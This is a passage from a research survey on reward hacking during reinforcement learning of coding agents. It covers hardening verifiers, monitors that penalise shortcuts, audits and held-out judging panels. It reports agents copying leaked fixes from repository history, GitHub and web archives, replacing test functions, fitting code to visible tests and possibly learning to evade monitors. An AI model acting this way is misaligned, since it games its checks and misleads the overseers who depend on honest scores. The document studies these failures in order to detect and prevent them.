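When Zhong and colleagues hardened KernelBench with the hacker-fixer loop, they checked each repair against the benchmark's own reference solution. The task instructions show submissions that use a standard PyTorch function to compile custom GPU code, but the reference solution never uses this function. When the fixers blocked it along with some exploits, the reference solution still passed, and nothing detected that the fix had ruled out the approach recommended in the instructions.

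This was the main reason the verifier accepted no honest submissions in the middle rounds. The results below are for honest work before the team relaxed the verifier's defences.

| Round | Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest attempts accepted (%) | Claude Opus 4.7, honest attempts accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 94 | 22 |
| Final | 0 | 0 |

The brief recovery at round 11 came from a synthetic test. While importing repairs from other tasks, the fixer wrote a small submission that used the blocked function, saw the submission fail, and narrowed the defence responsible. No attacks succeeded against this version either. But the fixers on other tasks had not run the same test, and their shared repairs brought back the broader defence in the last two rounds.

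Synthetic tests can therefore catch this kind of error when their author thinks of the missing case, but the result for Claude suggests that they can still miss others. Another defence, which isolated each trial, broke submissions that connected directly to a lower-level mathematics library instead of using PyTorch. The fixer's small submission apparently didn't test for this, which may explain why most of Claude's honest work still failed.

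Zhong and colleagues eventually repaired the verifier by giving the fixer real, honest submissions that the final verifier had rejected and asking it to relax whatever had blocked them. This produced the high acceptance rates reported earlier.

An obvious improvement is to keep a varied set of honest solutions, as Zeng and colleagues did in the October version of the loop. In one of their Terminal Bench tasks, an agent has to write a command-line program that classifies images. It could pass the original verifier by looking up answers from the image filenames, because the verifier didn't check that the program used the images' contents. The fixer added that check. It also shortened the list of files copied to the grading sandbox, from the whole working directory to the outputs it expected.

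All 11 stored solutions passed the repaired verifier. A new solver then wrote an honest program whose launcher relied on a second file. That file was missing from the shortened list, so the launcher failed in the sandbox and the system rejected the repair. The fixer added the missing file to the list and kept the new check on image contents. The 11 stored solutions and another new solution then passed.

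The stored solutions came from the reference solution and from earlier attempts by weaker models, and evidently none of them needed the extra file. Replaying them again would have given the same result. Even if the 11 had been a random sample of honest solutions, their success would only have implied that the verifier rejects less than about 24% of honest work, by the same upper-bound calculation as before.

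The fixer added only one named file to the list, so an honest program that keeps its supporting code in a file with a different name would presumably still fail. Each new solve shows only that the verifier accepts one more approach, so it takes many solves to show that it accepts most approaches.

### Leaks that no test output can reveal

An author could in principle write a test for any output that a parser or judge gets wrong. Such a test wouldn't catch a leaked answer, because a copied patch can be correct. The verifier could give the correct verdict on every made-up patch while agents went on copying answers, and only the transcripts would show the copying.

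People have found several such leaks by reading what agents did. Zhong and colleagues cite a public report from September 2025 of the SWE-bench leak mentioned earlier. They also describe how a monitoring tool called Hodoscope uncovered a previously unknown leak of the same kind in Commit0, another coding benchmark. Hodoscope compares how often behaviours occur in different groups of transcripts and flags the distinctive ones for people to review. It therefore doesn't need a list of known exploits, but a person still has to decide whether an unusual behaviour is cheating.

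*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) gives a more detailed account from Poolside, a company that trains its own coding models. During one RL run, the model's score on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the public ranking, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't risen similarly, so the team suspected reward hacking. The transcripts showed the agent searching the repository's history for the commit that contained the fix.

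The score prompted the investigation, but no one could have found the cause from the score alone. A smaller rise, or one that appeared on several leaky benchmarks at once, might have been mistaken for progress. Adams and colleagues don't say whether the training tasks had the same leak, so we can't tell whether RL rewarded this search directly or just made the model more persistent in looking for useful information.

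The team removed the later history from the tasks and read more transcripts. Agents now tried to find the original project on GitHub, which hosts most of these repositories. Blocking GitHub helped but was awkward, because the system needed the site to install software and agents have legitimate reasons to read library source code. Agents also looked for reference solutions in web archives, other code-hosting sites and published software packages. A review of only the final patches would have missed the attempts that failed.

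Poolside found similar behaviour in other companies' models. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to extract the moves of a text adventure game from a video. An agent running on GPT-5.4 searched for the answer on a website about completing games quickly.

Reading transcripts can also show that the designers haven't decided what counts as cheating. In another Terminal Bench task, which involves reproducing an image-rendering program, Poolside's agent found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues are reluctant to call this cheating, since relating a problem to one already solved is an important engineering skill. For SWE-Bench Pro tasks, they have tried adding an instruction that forbids copying existing solutions. This made the rule explicit and, in early tests, reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

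The history leak also shows that finding a bug in one set of transcripts doesn't fix it elsewhere. Someone had reported it on SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, months before Poolside ran into it. The team then found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's environments, along with a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual. Real transcripts were essential for discovering this kind of leak, but once it was known, a program could have found further instances by checking each repository for commits later than the task's starting point.

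Automated review of transcripts has a similar limit. Adams and colleagues are building model judges that flag reward hacking, and early versions worked well on the types they were designed to find, but the team acknowledges that such judges catch only known types. A judge written from a list of past exploits is limited by what its author knows, much as a set of synthetic tests is, even though it reads real transcripts. The team therefore also has people and models read samples without looking for a particular exploit, and says that simple improvements to the tools for reading transcripts helped people find many more problems.

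### What today's transcripts leave out

Each behaviour appears in a sample of transcripts about as often as the current policy produces it. If an exploit appears in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. If training later makes the exploit a thousand times as common, a sample of the same size will contain about ten examples, but by then the verifier will have been rewarding the exploit for some time.

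Exploits can also change form during training. The code strings in Gaia2 became more complex as training went on, so early transcripts might have contained ordinary messages, or simpler strings that the judge could still handle. At Poolside, searching the web became more useful once the local history no longer held the answer. Transcripts sampled before then could have made the history look like the only problem, because agents that found the fix there had little reason to search further.

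Honest solutions also change as the policy gets stronger. Most of the solutions that Zeng and colleagues stored came from weaker models, and a stronger policy might solve the same tasks in ways that none of those models tried. A verifier that accepts all the stored solutions could still penalise the policy for finding a better one.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that hardening could continue during training as the policy becomes more capable, although they haven't tested this. It would need a steady supply of fresh rollouts, because transcripts collected before training can't show how the verifier will handle behaviour the policy hasn't yet learned. The older transcripts are still worth keeping to check whether a repair has broken something that used to work.

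## Can a verifier be repaired while training runs?

Hardening a verifier during training requires fresh rollouts, a way to find new exploits in them, and a way to stop rewarding those exploits before they spread. *The Verification Horizon* describes an RL run that had all three and trained on coding tasks. The Qwen Team kept the tests unchanged and added a monitor that read each transcript and cut the reward when it detected a shortcut. The team kept adding to the monitor's list of shortcuts as the policy changed.

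In the review described earlier, rollouts that retrieved a finished solution passed more often than average, even after the team had closed the known leaks. Whether an agent finds such a solution depends on where it looks, so the team argues that hardening the starting environment can't completely rule out such retrieval.

### The monitoring cycle

1. **Log.** The system records the commands, network requests, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch of every rollout.
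2. **Penalise.** The monitor compares this record with its list of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, what the behaviour might leak, and how to respond. A match brings a penalty on individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, which reduces the reward for the shortcut.
3. **Review.** After each interval of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of the current policy's rollouts. It gives priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
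4. **Update.** New shortcuts that recur in the sample join the list for the next interval.

Giving priority to passing rollouts makes sense because a shortcut that fails the tests earns no reward. But a new shortcut has to recur before it is added to the list, and until then it earns full reward.

Penalising an exploit can also discourage it when every other rollout in the group fails, which repairing the tests can't do. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts on a hard task contains 4 hacks and 12 honest failures. If a repair makes the hacks fail, all 16 rollouts score 0 and every advantage is zero, so the update doesn't make the hack rarer. If a penalty gives each hack a score of −1 instead, the hacks have an advantage of −1.73 and the honest failures +0.58. This matters more during a run than before it, because the policy may already have learned the exploit.

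### Fewer passes, but more of them clean

The team used three versions of SWE-bench to compare Qwen-Turbo trained with the monitor and without it. The last column below is the sum of the two kinds of pass.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Unflagged passes (%) | Flagged passes (%) | All passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.49 | 41.35 | 77.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 64.98 | 0.70 | 65.68 |
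| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.73 | 23.76 | 74.49 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.33 | 0.84 | 67.17 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | 33.43 | 20.61 | 54.04 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | 50.27 | 0.13 | 50.40 |
| Average | No | 40.22 | 28.57 | 68.79 |
| Average | Yes | 60.53 | 0.56 | 61.09 |

Monitoring lowered the average test pass rate from 68.8% to 61.1%, but when flagged passes are counted as failures, as the team does, it improved the model's performance by about 20 percentage points. In the run without the monitor, clean performance also dropped sharply late in training, which the test pass rate could hide.

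The improvement seems to come mainly from the policy using shortcuts less often. Without the monitor, 37.76% of rollouts contained flagged behaviour, and 64.6% of the remaining rollouts passed. With the monitor, 1.31% were flagged, and 61.3% of the rest passed. The monitored policy's unflagged attempts passed no more often, but there were many more of them. The comparison is rough because the unmonitored policy may have used shortcuts mostly on hard tasks, in which case its unflagged attempts would have been on easier ones.

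A bigger problem is that the monitor also determines which rollouts count as clean, so any hack it misses counts as a success. The team's example patterns all involve finding an existing fix, such as looking up the original pull request. None covers fitting code to visible tests, which appeared in 30% of rollouts in the earlier review. If the monitor's full list also omitted it, such rollouts would have counted as clean in both runs. Training against a monitor can also teach a policy to avoid triggering it.

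The monitor can also wrongly fail an agent that searches the history, finds nothing useful and then fixes the bug itself. The unmonitored model may have been able to solve some of its flagged tasks without help from the history, so 40.22% probably understates its ability.

### Verifiers kept out of training

A fairer test would use a verifier that had no influence on the policy. *No Free Checker* proposes such a test for robots. At each checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, testers take the rollouts that the training verifier passed and give them to a panel of other verifiers. They then report the share that the panel rejects. For a whole run, the survey recommends the ratio

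Δ_panel / Δ_training

where each Δ is the change in average score between the first and last checkpoints. Suppose the training verifier's score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.50 to 0.59. The ratio is 0.3, so the panel confirms 30% of the gain. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the reward rose. The ratio is unstable when the training gain is small, so testers should report both changes as well.

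The survey found no robotics team that had run this protocol, but researchers have used versions of it on language models. Huang and colleagues detected hacking of their fine-tuned judge by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o grade the policy's new answers. With their other verifiers, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades.

This remedy needs verifiers whose mistakes differ from those of the training verifier. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for accuracy against human graders, which is about as well as human graders agree with one another. The panel members could still all make the same errors, and a panel that applies the training judge's rubric also doesn't check for anything the rubric omits.

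A held-out panel detects hacking but doesn't repair the verifier. A team can use the panel's verdicts to decide whether to stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint or look for a flaw. If the team adds those verdicts to the reward, the policy starts training against the panel, and the team needs a new panel to check the result.

### Correcting the update with audits

Some outside judgement is unavoidable, as Moya and colleagues show. The verifier gives the same verdicts whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so training produces the same distribution of rollouts, rewards and gradients in both cases. A program given only a record of these, however detailed, can't determine whether all the accepted responses are correct. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without putting correct responses at risk.

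The Qwen Team's monitor avoids this limit because it uses outside information, namely a judgement about which ways of finding a fix are acceptable. Moya and colleagues get outside information from audits, which determine whether particular accepted responses are correct.

The obvious way to use an audit is to make the responses that fail it less likely. But hacks and correct responses depend on the same parameters, so this can make correct responses less likely too. The team therefore adds a correction to the usual update that has no effect on how fast the acceptance rate is rising:

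*u* = −λ *P*⊥ ∇*p*_A

Here *p*_A is the probability of the hacks that the audits have found, and ∇*p*_A is its gradient. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and *P*⊥ removes the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so if the correction doesn't change how fast their total probability grows, any probability it takes from hacks must go to correct responses.

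On the digit-replacement task described earlier, only 2.2% of responses were correct under ordinary GRPO. With the correction and an audit of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct. Auditing each accepted response with probability 1/4 still gave 95.2%.

A program could do the audits in these experiments because it could compute the correct digits. In a run with 512 outputs a step, half of them accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs would take 64 audits a step, or 64,000 over 1,000 steps. People could not check that many long coding rollouts. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that the audits cover every hack the policy produces. The partial audits worked without meeting the second condition, but the task had only one simple hack.

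The team also derives a limit on *q*, the share of accepted responses that are hacks:

*q*(*t*) ≤ e^(−λκ*t*) *q*(0) + (*D* / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκ*t*))

where κ measures how effective the correction is and *D* is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacking. The first term shrinks as training continues, so the hacks present at the start matter less and less. The second doesn't disappear while the verifier keeps rewarding hacks, although a stronger correction makes it smaller. The correction therefore has to continue for as long as that pressure lasts.

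### Penalties based on imperfect warnings

Most teams will have to rely on warnings that take fewer resources to produce but are less accurate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares ways of using them on Qwen3-4B in two environments. One gives partial reward for sycophancy in medical conversations. The other sets coding problems, but its verifier doesn't check that the test function it runs is still the original one.

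In the first results from the coding environment, the model exploited this gap in 0.09% of attempts before training. It learned the exploit within 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, and after 200 steps about 79% of its solutions to test problems were hacks. This is a clearer case of a model learning a rare exploit through training than the EleutherAI experiments, where models hardly learned to hack unless the prompt told them to. Here, the prompt named the test function but didn't mention that a solution could replace it.

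In response to a warning, the team either subtracted a penalty from the reward or dropped the flagged rollout from the update. It ran each version three times.

| Source of the warning | Accuracy during training | Result with penalties | Result with dropped rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 100% | About 0% hacks | 0.9% hacks |
| Probe | About 80% | 0% hacks | Hacking took over in one run |
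| Language-model judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacks | Hacking took over in two runs |

The probe was a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 85% to 95% of the hacks but also flagged a lot of honest work.

Penalties worked better than dropping rollouts because they push the policy away from hacking, whereas dropping a rollout only withholds the reward. Even when the team used an exact check and dropped every rollout that hacked, hacking slowly increased. Some correct solutions also replaced the test function, and since these stayed in the update, the policy kept learning to replace it.

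Penalties can also fail if they are too small. A correct solution earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for proper formatting, and the penalty cancelled the 3 points. In one test, the team deliberately reduced the exact check's accuracy to 90%. A hack then had an expected reward of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

while an honest failure earned only 0.5. Hacking took over in one of the three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. In general, if a hack would earn *R* points and the monitor catches it with probability *d*, the penalty has to be larger than *R*/*d* to make hacking worse than failing honestly. Here that is 3.33 points. The formula is no forecast of a particular run, since the judge caught a similar share of hacks and its penalties still held.

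Larger penalties do more harm when a warning is wrong. GRPO gives a whole rollout one score, so a false alarm also discourages any good code in it. Penalizing flagged rollouts and dropping them both impaired learning when the judge supplied the warnings. At equal accuracy, dropping rollouts left coding performance about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). The Qwen Team's token-level penalties may reduce this problem, because they can target the part of the rollout containing the shortcut.

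*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares two ways to penalize rollouts that show signs of a shortcut. The first subtracts the same amount from each of them. The second reduces the credit for those with high rewards and barely changes those that earned almost nothing. The second worked better, presumably because successful hacks drive the policy towards hacking. Both substantially reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B and restored much of its coding performance.

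Inoculation prompting is a remedy that needs no monitor. Developers state in the training prompt that using the exploit is acceptable, then remove that instruction after training. They want the model to associate hacking with the instruction and stop when it is gone. Results on Qwen3-4B varied widely, and in some runs the model learned the exploit almost completely. The method worked better in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, where it nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction. But it reduced genuine success early in training, and the model only partly recovered.

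Khalifa and colleagues got a better result by removing hacks from the fine-tuning examples before RL. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout RL, and the true reward reached about 0.78. This filtering needs an accurate check of correctness only once, on a fixed set of examples, but it can't help with an exploit that first appears during RL.

All these warnings require some knowledge of what hacking looks like. The probe, for instance, was trained on examples that included the same loophole it later had to detect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a harder test, in which monitors are trained on data from outside the environments where they have to work. This is closer to the problem a developer faces when a policy finds an exploit nobody has seen.

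### Rewarding the policy for reporting exploits

The policy is often the first to find a new exploit, so one proposal is to reward it for reporting exploits. After finishing a task, the policy could submit a bug report in place of its solution. A separate reviewer would check the report, and a valid report would earn more reward than the exploit. The developers would then repair the verifier and return the task to training.

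The proposal depends on how well the reviewer can recognise a valid report. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point, an accepted report earns 2 and a rejected one loses 1. If the reviewer accepts 60% of valid reports, a valid report has an expected reward of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, which is less than the exploit earns. The reviewer would have to accept more than two thirds of valid reports for reporting to have the higher expected reward.

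People could not review every report from a run with hundreds of rollouts a step. If a model reviews them instead, the policy can learn to write reports that convince the model but describe no real exploit. Supporters suggest a more objective test, in which a weaker model tries to use the report. If that model's reward rises sharply on a random selection of tasks, the exploit is real. After a repair, the same report should no longer help. The test would work best for exploits that apply to many tasks, and less well for a gap in a single task's tests.

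Developers must also decide what to do with the attempt that found the exploit. Rewarding it would reinforce the hack, but penalising it might make the policy less likely to report exploits. They could leave the attempt out of the update and reward only the report, but a policy that finds a bug early would then have little incentive to finish the task properly.

The policy also has to write some reports before training can reinforce them. Describing the option in the prompt would probably be enough to produce the first few. The idea is still only a proposal, and whether reporting would then replace hacking is an open question.

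### Treating the verifier as an institution

A broader proposal is to surround the verifier with procedures like those institutions use when no single official is fully reliable. The proposal is motivated by a difference in information. The policy gets a verdict on every rollout, but the verifier's information about what people want comes from a limited supply of human judgements. More computing power gives the policy more chances to find a mistake, but it provides no information about what the right verdict would have been.

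Under this proposal, a policy could appeal when a task is impossible or a verifier is wrong. This would remove tasks on which only an exploit can earn reward. An appeal would have to include evidence that someone else can check, such as proof that a necessary file is missing. The policy would also state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and lose points equal to the square of its error. It would lose 0.81 points for a failed appeal made with 90% confidence and 0.09 for one made with 30% confidence, so exaggerating its chances would lower its score on average.

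After each task, the policy would have to report any cheating, with a separate reward for honesty. The main verifier would independently look for hacks, using a growing archive of past ones. A more expensive judge would settle disagreements between the two and audit a random sample of cases where neither reported a hack, since the policy could have failed to report one that the verifier missed.

The random audits have the best experimental support, because they supply the kind of information that Moya and colleagues used. The other parts may help direct expensive checks to the right rollouts, but each adds another judgement that the policy can learn to influence. A verifier that keeps generating new tests could also become so strict that it rejects every honest solution. The arrangement still relies on the final judge, and scoring the policy's predictions only teaches the policy to predict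 that judge's decisions, including its mistakes.

### Does the verifier have to keep changing?

The Qwen Team claims that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", so the verifier has to evolve with the policy. A fixed verifier can stop working because the policy learns to hack it, or because the policy passes every task and the rewards no longer distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The second problem affects even a perfect verifier. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues with real access rules, the exact verifier gave no learning signal in more than half of the training steps because the task was too easy. The natural response when tasks are too easy is to keep the verifier and find harder ones.

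The Qwen Team's results show much less hacking with an updated monitor than with no monitor, at least as measured by the monitor itself. But the published comparison doesn't include a monitor that kept its original list throughout. Such a monitor might have done almost as well, in which case most of the benefit came from having a monitor, not from updating it.

The team's other experiments don't test the claim directly either. The interactive web-page judge was a better design than its predecessors, but the team doesn't report changing it as the policy improved. Another experiment trained a model on feedback that engineers had given in past conversations. A third used an agent to evaluate whole software projects, and the team revised the agent's instructions four times. Over the first three revisions, the share of tasks on which the agent chose the best of several projects rose from 57.9%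 to 67.4%. The last revision added long lists of prohibitions, and the share fell to 59.6%. All five versions judged projects from the same fixed collection, so the experiment shows that revising a verifier can help or harm, but not that a stronger policy makes revision necessary.

The rest of the team's case is argument, based on Rice's theorem and the general principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people or models optimise for it. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. This doesn't support the team's claim, because the theorem applies to updated verifiers as much as to fixed ones and doesn't depend on how capable the policy is. A verifier can also avoid the difficulty by rejecting any program it can't check, though it will then reject some correct programs.

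Other experiments give the claim more support. The verifier that accepted near misses in the decimal sums became much less accurate as the policy learned to produce them, and the weak judge misjudged a growing share of medical answers. In both cases, the verifier stayed the same while training changed the outputs it judged.

But some fixed verifiers have remained reliable during training. When the renamed train puzzles supplied the reward, the gap between the two scores stayed close to zero for about 500 steps. Policies trained with the exact verifier for access rules also improved on the true measure. These were small models on precisely defined tasks, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended coding, but they suggest that the claim is too broad. A verifier that checks the whole requirement may not need to change, while one that checks only part of it is likely to become less reliable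 as the policy improves.

In the audit experiment, Moya and colleagues never changed their verifier, but the audits kept providing new information about which accepted responses were correct. This suggests a weaker version of the claim that is easier to defend: training needs ongoing information about whether the policy's current outputs are correct, and rewriting the verifier is only one way to use it.

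A direct test of the Qwen Team's claim would train policies of increasing capability with three monitors: one with a fixed list, one with an updated list, and one with a fixed list that got as much review before training as the updated list got during it. People or tests with no role in training would then score the results. If the thoroughly reviewed fixed list did as well as the updated one, even for the strongest policies and the longest runs, that would count heavily against the claim. If it fell further behind the updated list as policies became more capable, that would provide the evidence the claim currently lacks.
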